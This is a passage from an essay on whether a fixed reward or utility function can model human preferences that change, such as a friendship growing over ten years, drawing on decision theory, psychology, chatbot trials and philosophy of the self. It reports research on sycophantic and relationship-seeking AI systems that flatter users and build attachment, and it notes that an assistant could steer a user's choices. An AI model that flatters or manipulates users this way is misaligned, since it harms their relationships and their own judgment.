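Let an afternoon with the stranger always score 1 and an afternoon with Mara score 1 + 2k. When Jonas first meets Mara, k is 0 and both afternoons score 1. After 520 weekly afternoons, or ten years, k is about 0.995 and an afternoon with Mara scores 2.99. Jonas's preference has changed under the same reward function. The contradiction disappears because an afternoon with Mara at k = 0 and one at k = 0.995 now count as different steps, which can have different rewards.

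Bowling and colleagues allow for this in a version of their theorem where the preferences belong to a designer instead of the agent. The designer's description of the state can include information that isn't needed to predict what happens next, including a small machine that keeps track of the relevant past. One such device is a reward machine, which has a finite number of internal states, a rule for moving between them, and a reward function for each move. A crude one for friendship might have the states "strangers", "acquaintances" and "friends".

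Reward machines have only finitely many states, so they cannot keep an exact count that grows forever. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared seventeen ways of specifying a system's objective. They proved that reward machines and linear temporal logic (a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until") can each express some tasks that the other cannot. They suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimise in general.

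How much memory would be enough? The single number k was a guess. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to derive the smallest sufficient memory from the preferences themselves. Two histories can share a memory state if they meet three conditions:

1. The physical situation is now the same.
2. Every plan for the future is exactly as good after one history as after the other.
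3. Both of these remain true after any next step that the two histories have in common.

Suppose two versions of Jonas's life differ only in whether he and Mara went to the lake before or after the coast. If the order doesn't affect how good any future plan would be, the memory can represent both lives the same way. But if he also broke a promise to her in one version, an apology would be worth more in that version, so the memory has to distinguish them. The condition about next steps prevents merging pasts whose differences only cancel on average, for instance because one makes Sunday better if Mara is well and the other makes it better if she is ill.

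Haskell proves that any memory that supports the same step-by-step evaluation must make at least these distinctions. This memory is therefore the smallest that works, but it may still be large. It might be a single number for one person and an entire diary for another.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. The number of time periods must be finite. The person must be able to compare any plan following one past with any plan following another, such as a quiet year after a bereavement and a quiet year after a wedding. Preferences must also be dynamically consistent, which means that, whatever happens, Jonas will later agree with the plans he made earlier for that situation. People who change their minds about what matters don't satisfy this condition.

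A memory that is sufficient for Jonas's preferences may also be insufficient for planning. Jonas can value two pasts equally even though they leave him with different options, and Haskell notes that the state must then record the difference. If Jonas forgot Mara's birthday and doesn't care, his preferences give an assistant no reason to remember that he forgot. But if Mara is hurt and won't come on Sunday, an assistant that has discarded this information will make bad plans.

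### Have Jonas's tastes changed at all?

Over ten years with Mara, Jonas learned that she is good company, which changed his beliefs, and came to care about her, which changed his tastes. Haskell gives conditions under which a memory separates into a part that affects beliefs and a part that affects tastes, but warns that behaviour alone may not reveal which of them a remembered fact affects. Jonas would choose Mara whether the change was in his beliefs or his tastes. The difference would show only if he learned something that overturned the belief, for example that she had been bored on most of their walks.

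In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further, arguing in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. They explained apparent changes in taste by consumption capital. Someone who has listened to a lot of music, for example, gets more out of the next hour of it. She produces music appreciation from her time and accumulated experience, so she can produce more of it as her experience grows, even though her desire for it stays the same. By this account, Jonas has always wanted companionship, and ten years of accumulated capital have made Mara a very good source of it.

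In other economic models, the past has the opposite effect. In a simple model of habit, the benefit of consuming an amount c is u(c − H), where H is a stock built up by past consumption. A person who gets used to comfort then needs more of it to be equally satisfied. Both kinds of model use a fixed function that takes a record of the past as an input.

Stigler and Becker had good reason to hold tastes fixed, because an economist who can cite a change in tastes whenever behaviour changes can account for any behaviour without explaining much. But nobody can directly measure friendship capital either, so an economist could cite changes in it just as freely. Calling what Jonas wants "companionship" also suggests that anyone with the right capital could supply it. If the shared past matters in its own right, as some philosophers of love believe, the state has to record who was there as well as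 the memories and habits that remain.

Treating friendship as capital also means valuing each afternoon partly for its effect on later ones. In the model with k, a first afternoon with Mara and one with the stranger both score 1, but the afternoon with Mara also raises the score of later ones. If the stranger offers no such prospect, a system that maximises the total will choose Mara from the first day. People sometimes see a new acquaintance in the hope of becoming friends, but few would recognise this calculation as the reason they kept meeting.

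### When almost any behaviour fits

The ease of the repair is also a reason to doubt it, since a utility function with no limits on its form can fit any life. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a similar trick with rewards. If an agent gets +1 whenever it follows a fixed rule for choosing actions and −1 whenever it doesn't, that rule is optimal, whatever it is. Tan and colleagues add that even an "agent" that does nothing maximises some utility function. Adding memory to the state has the same weakness if designers may add anything. Once the state contains the entire history, r(t; h) depends only on the current state and the latest step, so it is a Markov reward for anyone who satisfies the four axioms.

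This doesn't make the theorems themselves empty, because they concern preferences between lotteries, and people can report preferences that break the axioms. If Jonas prefers a walk to lunch, lunch to the cinema, and the cinema to a walk, no utility function over those three outcomes represents his preferences. Treating "the cinema when the alternative was a walk" as a separate outcome would remove the cycle. But if every preference that breaks the axioms can be redescribed this way, the theory is consistent with any preferences. The claim that someone maximises a fixed function therefore gets its content from restrictions on what counts as a different outcome or state.

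By this standard, the model with k has some value because, unlike a full diary of Jonas's life, it can make a false prediction. It predicts that if Jonas and Mara don't meet for a year, k falls to 0.59 and an afternoon together is worth 2.18 instead of 2.99. Many old friends would disagree, since they pick up where they left off.

A richer function is also harder to use. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, making choices that satisfy the axioms exactly takes an impractical amount of computation. They conclude that any representation of preferences has to balance how much it can express against how easily a system can learn it and act on it. For Jonas's assistant, a slightly wrong model with three or four numbers may be more useful than a perfect one that takes too long to compute.

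### Values with no common scale

Everything so far has assumed completeness, which many philosophers reject because of preferential gaps like the one between Jonas's job abroad and staying near Mara. If a utility function represented his preferences, having no preference either way would mean that u(job) = u(stay). He prefers the same job with a slightly higher salary, so u(better-paid job) > u(job) = u(stay), and he would have to prefer the better-paid job to staying. He doesn't, so no utility function can represent his preferences. Bowling and colleagues accept the distinction this argument relies on, between being equally happy with an apple or a banana and having no preference between them.

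In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that things can be compared only in some respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. Similarly, there may be no common measure for comparing a walk on the beach with breakfast. The paper concludes that writing down a reward function already excludes goals that involve incomparable values, and it calls for researchers to consider other ways of describing goals. Tan and colleagues report experiments in which people have incomplete preferences.

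The main defence of completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose Jonas is staying near Mara in a good flat. He has no preference between this and the job abroad, so he might swap one for the other. He also has no preference between the job abroad and staying near Mara in a slightly worse flat, so he might swap again. He would then have traded a good flat for a worse one in the same town. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump, and Johan Gustafsson used one in 2022 to defend completeness.

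Tan and colleagues reply with arguments by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. Jonas is safe if he never accepts an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. He gave up the good flat, so he refuses the worse one. This seems enough to answer the money pump argument. Jonas can follow the rule only if he remembers what he has turned down, so a person with incomplete preferences avoids exploitation by letting his choices depend on history.

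A more practical defence is that Jonas will eventually have to choose, and an observer can then infer a ranking from his choice. But people can choose without a ranking, as when they toss a coin. Tan and colleagues worry about an assistant that ignores this. If its function ranks every pair of careers, the assistant may steer Jonas towards one before he has formed any preference.

A fixed set of functions, however, can represent the gaps in Jonas's preferences, so incompleteness is an objection to using one function but not to using fixed ones. One function might give more weight to his career and another to his friendships, and he prefers A to B only if every function scores A higher. To represent such gaps, Tan and colleagues recommend methods that include utilities made up of several numbers and utilities given as a range. When the functions disagree, the set doesn't select an option,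 and the assistant has to ask Jonas or leave the decision to him. The assistant should probably do that anyway when he is deciding whether to move away from his closest friend.

Jonas's preferences might also violate the axioms if he treats loyalty as a limit on what he will do instead of weighing it against enjoyment. Suppose a year of cycling every Sunday scores 10 for enjoyment and −1 for loyalty, while a year that includes Mara scores 6 and +1. Jonas wants as much expected enjoyment as possible without expected loyalty falling below zero. He prefers the year with Mara, because the cycling year breaks the limit. But a coin toss between the two has an expected loyalty of 0 and an expected enjoyment of 8, so he prefers it to the year with Mara. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximising a reward under constraints may not reduce to maximising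 one reward.

Here the axiom seems more sensible than the constraint. If the coin lands the wrong way, Jonas neglects Mara for a year, and it won't comfort her that he was loyal on average. He could adopt a stricter limit that forbids any chance of neglecting her, but that would violate continuity, since no improvement in the rest of his life could justify even a tiny risk. It would also be very hard to live by, because almost anything he does, including taking a new job, carries some small risk of leaving him less time for her.

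### Knowing in advance how attachment grows

The most serious practical problem with the repair is the rule for updating k. No evidence supports raising it by one per cent of the remaining distance after each afternoon. Applied to everyone Jonas knows, the rule would make a colleague with whom he has eaten 500 dull lunches nearly as dear to him as Mara. His attachment to Mara may have come mostly from the few weeks after his father's funeral, in which case the rule should give far more weight to help in a crisis than to ordinary afternoons. It would also need to account for quarrels, apologies and long silences, which may affect each friendship differently.

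Engineers could try to learn the rule from data instead, but Subramani and colleagues point out that many existing methods for learning rewards assume a Markov reward and use a model that takes only a single step as input. Such a model cannot learn how attachment grows unless someone has already included a measure of attachment, or the relevant history, in the description of that step. No one can observe k directly either, so the assistant would have to infer it from the choices that k is supposed to explain, while also inferring how k changes and how much it matters.

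Some attachments may be impossible to describe in advance. If Bagley is right that friends work out their standards together, a function written on the day Jonas and Mara met would have to specify what each of them would come to find funny, moving or worthwhile in every course their friendship could take. If there is a fact about each of these cases, the function exists, but nobody could have written it down at the time, and Jonas and Mara could have discovered only the small part that their own friendship reached. Even a complete function would not settle whether an assistant should serve Jonas's current preferences or those he would have after another ten years.

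## How much do people's preferences change, and what changes them?

A fixed function with a memory needs a rule for how experience changes preferences, and nobody could write one for Jonas and Mara. But psychologists and economists have measured how much ordinary preferences change and tested some of the causes.

A change in someone's survey answers can reflect a change in tastes, a change in beliefs, or measurement noise, and few studies can distinguish all three. If Jonas rates rowing 6 out of 7 before his first lesson and 3 after it, he may have lost his taste for it, learned that it isn't the gentle exercise he wanted, or ticked a lower number because he was tired.

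### Thirteen weeks of ratings

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) collected unusually detailed data on preference change to set realistic rates of change in a test of AI assistants. Its 160 participants completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, crowds, planning and risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

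The main result is based on 470 events that had happened or were under way and had all six ratings on both occasions. After 17.5% of these events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points, the distance from "strongly like" to neutral. The figure depends heavily on that threshold, and would be 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two points and 6.6% with four.

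It is also hard to tell how much of the movement the events caused. People rarely give identical answers two weeks apart even when nothing has happened to them, so the 17.5% needs a comparison with periods without an event. The calibration appendix gives no such comparison, and the main estimate leaves out the delayed and cancelled events that might have provided one.

By a rough calculation, if each of the six ratings had an independent 13% chance of jumping three points for no reason, two to five of them would jump about 18% of the time. Random variation with a standard deviation of just over one point per rating would be enough to produce this, and that isn't much for a single question on a seven-point scale. Independent noise can't be the full explanation, because it would move an average of 2.2 ratings in the events that met the threshold, and the actual average was 2.6. Ratings therefore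 tended to jump together. The event could explain that, but so could a bad mood or careless answers on one survey.

Ratings moved a lot around a planned event in 17.5% of cases, but nobody yet knows how often the event was the reason. Researchers could use the released data to help find out. They could compare events that happened with events that fell through, although a cancelled holiday may change how people feel about holidays too. They could also check how far the 52 regular ratings moved in the same two weeks.

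The sample was also narrow. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, nearly all were under 40, and 80% were single. People who rate things for a living may be more consistent than most, or more bored by the task. The events were all new experiences that someone could plan two weeks ahead, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a bereavement or the slow growth of a friendship.

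### Preferences made up on the spot

Some apparent changes occur because people had no settled preference to begin with. People form constructed preferences while choosing or being asked, and *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of evidence that such preferences are common. What people say they want depends on the wording and order of questions, and on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options.

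In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of surviving five years but carried a risk of dying during or soon after the operation. Some participants read that 90 of every 100 patients survive the operation and the period just after it, and others read that 10 of every 100 die in that time. The two statements are equivalent, but 18% of the first group chose radiation, compared with 44% of the second.

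Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a stranger pattern in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people often put a higher price on the risky one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, whereas choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, using real money and tighter controls, but their results confirmed it.

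These reversals are a problem for anyone who wants to learn a utility function. The safe bet must score higher to fit people's choices but lower to fit their prices, so no single pair of scores fits both. Someone who trained a reward model only on choices would not see the conflict, because the data would include no prices.

Plott later argued that people do have stable preferences and discover them through practice and feedback. Some evidence supports this. John List found that experienced sports card traders were much less prone than beginners to overvalue things just because they owned them. Familiarity probably matters a lot. Jonas already prefers Mara to a stranger, but if an assistant asks whether he would rather see her for two hours every week or for a whole day each month, he may well make up the answer as he gives it.

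### Choosing and being hungry

Making a choice can change what a person likes. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two to take home, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. The women liked the chosen appliance more than before and the rejected one less.

For half a century psychologists took this as proof that choices change preferences. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that random error in people's ratings could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for the toaster and 4 for the coffee maker, but on the first day she happens to rate both 5. She then chooses the toaster because she prefers it. When she rates them again, she gives them 6 and 4, so the gap has widened even though her liking never changed.

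Later experiments avoided the problem. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen showed nonsense, so the choices could not reveal any existing preference. Participants still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had chosen for them. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that such effects are most common when the original preference was weak or uncertain. It also cites research on the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. Some long friendships may last partly for this reason, though an observer would struggle to tell a friend who stays out of loyalty from one who stays because of sunk costs.

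Bodily states such as hunger and sexual arousal have quicker effects, altering how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who expected to be hungry at delivery, 78% picked something unhealthy if they were also hungry when choosing, compared with 56% if they had just eaten. Their current hunger influenced the choice even though it had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later.

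A fixed function can take hunger as an input, just as it can take a record of the past. The office workers' mistake was in predicting how they would feel. People tend to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, a tendency that George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named projection bias in 2003.

### Do people foresee their own changes?

In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion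 because people seem to think they have only just become who they will always be.

The older group relied on memory and may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers could check this against an American survey that had measured the same people about a decade apart, and the remembered changes were roughly the right size. They had no equivalent check for tastes. Even for personality, measurement noise makes two measurements of an unchanged person differ, so surveys of this kind overstate how much people change.

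The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised the second objection. Someone may fully expect to change without knowing in which direction. If Jonas rates his love of adventure at 4 and thinks it equally likely to be 3 or 5 in ten years, his best single prediction is 4, which makes it look as if he expects no change even though he is certain he will change.

The same problem affects yes-or-no questions. The studies also asked people whether their favourite food, favourite music and best friend would be the same in ten years. Suppose everyone correctly believes they have a 40% chance of having a different best friend by then. Keeping the same friend is still the more likely outcome for each person, so everyone should answer "the same", and 40% of them will be wrong. The group would appear to suffer from the illusion even though everyone made the best possible prediction.

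One result is harder to explain away. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now. Anyone who seriously considered that their taste might change should have offered less for the future concert. The sums were hypothetical, but the illusion is probably real, even if the original comparisons exaggerate its size.

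The *HorizonBench* dataset allows a better test over shorter periods because its participants forecast their own ratings for every remaining survey. Researchers can compare each person's predictions with their later answers. If participants show projection bias, their predicted ratings should change less than their actual ratings, after accounting for noise.

### What stays the same

Over longer periods, people look much more stable. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies of personality to measure how well people kept their rank relative to others. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, so the most outgoing person in a group was still the most outgoing years later. Over intervals of about seven years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at around 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70.

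If we pick two people at random from the oldest group, where the correlation is 0.74, the one who was more outgoing at first has about a 77% chance of still being more outgoing seven years later. The chance is about 68% for college students, and it would be 50% if there were no stability. True stability is higher than these figures because measurement noise lowers the correlation.

Basic values show a similar pattern. Researchers have found that people in many cultures organise their values around a small set of themes, such as security, achievement and benevolence. When Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years, most kept much the same position relative to others in how strongly they held each value. An assistant that learned how much Jonas cares about security compared with other people would probably still be roughly right three years later.

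Rank-order correlations don't measure changes that everyone shares. If everyone became equally more cautious with age, the correlation would be 1 even though every person had changed. Long-term studies do find shared changes, such as a tendency for self-control to rise through adulthood. *Constructive Alignment* also describes research in which people increasingly favour emotionally meaningful relationships as they age and expect to have less time left. Jonas's growing preference for Mara's kitchen over a noisy party may be partly due to his being fifty, as well as to Mara.

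The evidence for stability comes mostly from long-term studies of broad traits and values, while the evidence for change comes mostly from experiments on preferences about snacks, bets and appliances. A person's concern for others may last for decades while how she acts on it keeps changing. This gives some support to designers who hope to find a fixed function that is general enough to stay accurate. But two people can care equally about benevolence and love entirely different friends, so an assistant could not work out from Jonas's stable benevolence score whom he wants to see on Sunday.

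### Does using AI change what people want?

Since 2025, researchers have run several randomised trials in which people talked to chatbots for weeks, or stopped talking to them. Most measured loneliness or wellbeing, and only a few measured what people wanted.

The most detailed evidence on wanting comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, talked about themselves and signalled that they cared about the user. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either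 personal matters or British politics.

At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Attachment, however, grew over the month. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness rose more steeply for the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, those who had talked to these versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the AI's style made no detectable difference to this interest a month later.

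Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, which psychologists know from research on addiction. If they are right, it matters a good deal for learning preferences, because "what Jonas prefers" could mean what he goes back to or what he enjoys, and the two can move in opposite directions. The averages support their interpretation better than the figures for individuals do. They report that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, but about 25% would do so if the two trends were random and unrelated, since there are four combinations of liking and wanting rising or falling. The comparison between versions is more persuasive. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more person wanted the AI more and liked it less.

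None of this improved people's mental health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and neither was distinguishable from zero. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked more directly whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to. In two of their experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, so many did not get the partner they had chosen. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking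 to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

Shi and colleagues also analysed 28 days of daily conversations by 981 people. Preferences about whom to turn to shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The number of people, the length and the types of conversation match those of a trial reported earlier in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), so these are probably two analyses of one experiment. The earlier analysis found no significant effects of the type of chatbot or conversation that people were assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Researchers can apparently detect a change in whom people would turn to even when they detect no change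 in loneliness in the same trial.

This change may reflect only new beliefs, not new tastes. Before their conversations, participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments expected a human to be more supportive than an AI, but also more judgmental. Someone who finds the AI kinder than she expected has learned something about AI, and may still want the same support as before. To show a change in taste, a trial would have to find that people's choices shifted more than their new beliefs could explain.

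Flattery may have a similar effect on where people turn for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that affirm whatever the user thinks. After three weeks, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from such a system as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Most preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Learning that the AI was agreeable could explain why participants went back to it. It less obviously explains why they found time with other people less satisfying, unless they had started to judge those people by a new standard.

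Trials of loneliness have had more mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is some evidence against claims that companion chatbots are addictive, but with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

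In another trial, University of British Columbia researchers had 296 new students spend two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The chatbot did no better than the journal, and only texting another student reduced loneliness, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

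*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and linked this to less interaction with other people. This doesn't establish that the companions caused the lower wellbeing, because people who already feel low or see few friends may be more likely to keep using them.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and in-person interactions rose by 0.18 more. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. People in the 14-day group also said they were still using AI less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the fall in use did not differ significantly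 between the groups.

These effects are small and uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the 14-day group but only 74% of the one-day group completing the main study's final survey. Still, the participants' explanations are plausible. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI.

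Zhao and colleagues' result suggests another way AI could affect what people come to value, although they did not measure tastes. If friendships grow out of shared occasions, an assistant could weaken Jonas's friendship with Mara without making him like her any less, just by answering the small questions he would otherwise have rung her about.

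## When preferences change, should the earlier or the later self decide?

A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

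Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, uses this case to test the ordinary belief that a person who has received a promise can always waive it if he is of sound mind. The husband has become middle-aged and cynical, but he is not ill or drunk. Parfit thinks the man's wife might still feel bound, because she gave her word to the young man she married, and the man now releasing her is only that man's later self.

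This rests on Parfit's view of what it takes for a person to survive. He compares people to nations. A nation survives through continuities in its people and institutions, which can be stronger or weaker, and once historians know how strong they were, there is no further fact to discover about whether it survived. Memory, intention and character similarly connect a person at one time to that person at another. Where these connections are weak, Parfit finds it natural to speak of successive selves, much as we divide Russian history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. He claims only that this view makes the wife's belief more plausible.

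The view also weakens the young man's claim to decide. Parfit allows that a person can perhaps bind only his present self. But if the older husband is different enough that he cannot release his wife from the promise, it is unclear why the younger one had any right to give away land that the older one would inherit. The case therefore supports the wife's loyalty to the young man more than it supports his authority over his own future.

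Parfit connects this with love by quoting Marcel Proust, whose narrator dreads losing his friends but dreads even more that he will one day not mind. Jonas could feel the same about the job abroad. If he takes it, the Sundays with Mara will end, and he expects that in ten years he will have other friends and won't miss her. That now seems worse to him than missing her, although the older Jonas will see nothing wrong with it.

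### When has a preference really changed?

Suppose Jonas finds out that his friend Mara has been repeating his secrets, and wants to see less of her. He has always wanted friends he can trust, and has learned that she isn't one. Philosophers call his wish to see Mara a derived preference, because it rests on another preference together with a belief. A fundamental preference doesn't rest on any other. When only a derived preference has changed, the later self should usually decide, since his fundamental preferences are the same and he knows more. A change in fundamental preferences gives us no such reason to favour the later self.

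Information can also cause a fundamental change without justifying it. If Mara died, the news might leave Jonas with no desire for anyone's company, but he wouldn't have inferred from her death that company is worthless. So when a change follows a discovery, we still have to ask whether the discovery was a reason for it.

Temptation is a different case. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed and that terror has interfered with the way they usually guide his actions. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts on seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she expects to live for many years. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. We are much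 more willing to accept that Brenda really wants the priest.

The distinction seems right, but nobody could draw it from behaviour alone, because Bill and Brenda make the same request. If Jonas deleted Mara's number during a week when he was furious, we would need to know a lot about him to tell whether he had stopped caring about her.

### Serving the present self

When a person's preferences really change, the simplest answer is that he should act on what he values now. Yoaav Isaacs defends this as ordinary decision theory, in which a person maximises expected utility according to his current beliefs and utilities. Rational choice means finding ways to achieve one's ends, and ends that a person has abandoned or not yet adopted aren't his.

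One of Pettigrew's examples seems to refute this. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love such a trip now but probably won't at ninety, so it would be silly to pay. A defender of the present self can agree, because Erik presumably now wants to go on rides only if he enjoys them, which makes his desire conditional on its own persistence.

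Ideals are harder because they usually lack this condition. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and his desire did not depend on whether he would keep it. He later lost it. Carroll and colleagues, who turn several of the answers in this debate into formal objectives for AI systems, adapt his story to a man whose assistant could push him into a poet's life that he would then dislike. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension payments to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money. If only present values count, he should make the commitment now and undo it at retirement if he can.

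This answer gives full weight to Jonas's dread of becoming indifferent to Mara. His later self's contentment matters only as far as Jonas cares about it today. But this protects the friendship only while Jonas feels loyal. Once he is abroad and his feelings have cooled, the same principle will imply that he should stop ringing her.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested looking instead at higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Jonas would ask which of the two men he would rather become. This can help somebody like Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. But higher-order preferences also change. The older Jonas may be glad to be someone who doesn't cling to old friends, and Pettigrew objects that we then face the same problem of choosing between earlier and later preferences, this time higher-order ones.

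### Letting each self judge its own time

Another answer divides a life between its selves, so that each has authority over its own years. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who favours adventure when young and quiet when old. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, puts numbers on how each self rates the two periods:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
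| Old self | −3 | 7 |

If each self judges only its own time, youth scores 10 and old age scores 7. The young self's contempt for quiet and the old self's embarrassment about the adventures don't count. Krister Bykvist defends this way of scoring the periods of a life. It is appealing because a twenty-year-old who despises gardening shouldn't make a seventy-year-old's happy afternoon in the garden worse.

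Moreno replies that the −5 could mean two things. The young self may mean that he would hate a quiet life if he had to lead it today. In that case he does not disagree with the old man, and ignoring the number is harmless. Or he may mind that he will end up leading a quiet life. Then his attitude is about the same thing as the old man's, and Moreno finds it arbitrary to ignore the young self's attitude merely because it concerns a later time.

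Love shows the force of this objection. Jonas's wish to still care about Mara at sixty is about what happens at sixty, not what he would enjoy now, so the own-time rule discards it. The rule would also discard every vow to go on loving someone.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) applies a similar restriction to choices between whole lives. His best example is a person who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. Her preferences therefore can't determine which life is better for her.

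He then shows that two natural principles conflict. One is that a life is good for you if you would favour it while leading it. The other is that if you would prefer one life to another whichever of them you led, it is the better life for you. Suppose a person would rate two lives like this:

| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The self who leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| The self who leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

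Both selves prefer life 1, so by the second principle it is better. But the self who leads life 1 is indifferent to it (0), while the self who leads life 2 likes it (6), so by the first principle life 2 is good and life 1 isn't. Bykvist gives up the second principle. He compares these two scores and chooses life 2, because how you would have felt about a life you never lead has no bearing on how good that life is for you.

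The self in life 2 might regret missing life 1, but Bykvist answers that the 6 represents her attitude to her life as a whole, so it already includes any painful regret. The unmarried person should therefore compare how much she would like being married if she were married with how much she would like being single if she were single.

Suppose Jonas would rate his life at 9 if he went abroad and at 8 if he stayed. By Bykvist's rule, going abroad is better for him, however much the Jonas who stays would have hated to lose Mara. But a drug that made Jonas easily contented could also raise his rating of life abroad. Bykvist guards against this by assuming that all the preferences are rational, autonomous and authentic. That is a fair way to isolate one problem, but we still need another account of which changes produce authentic preferences. He also sets aside conflicts over time and the creation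 of new desires.

### Adding up the selves

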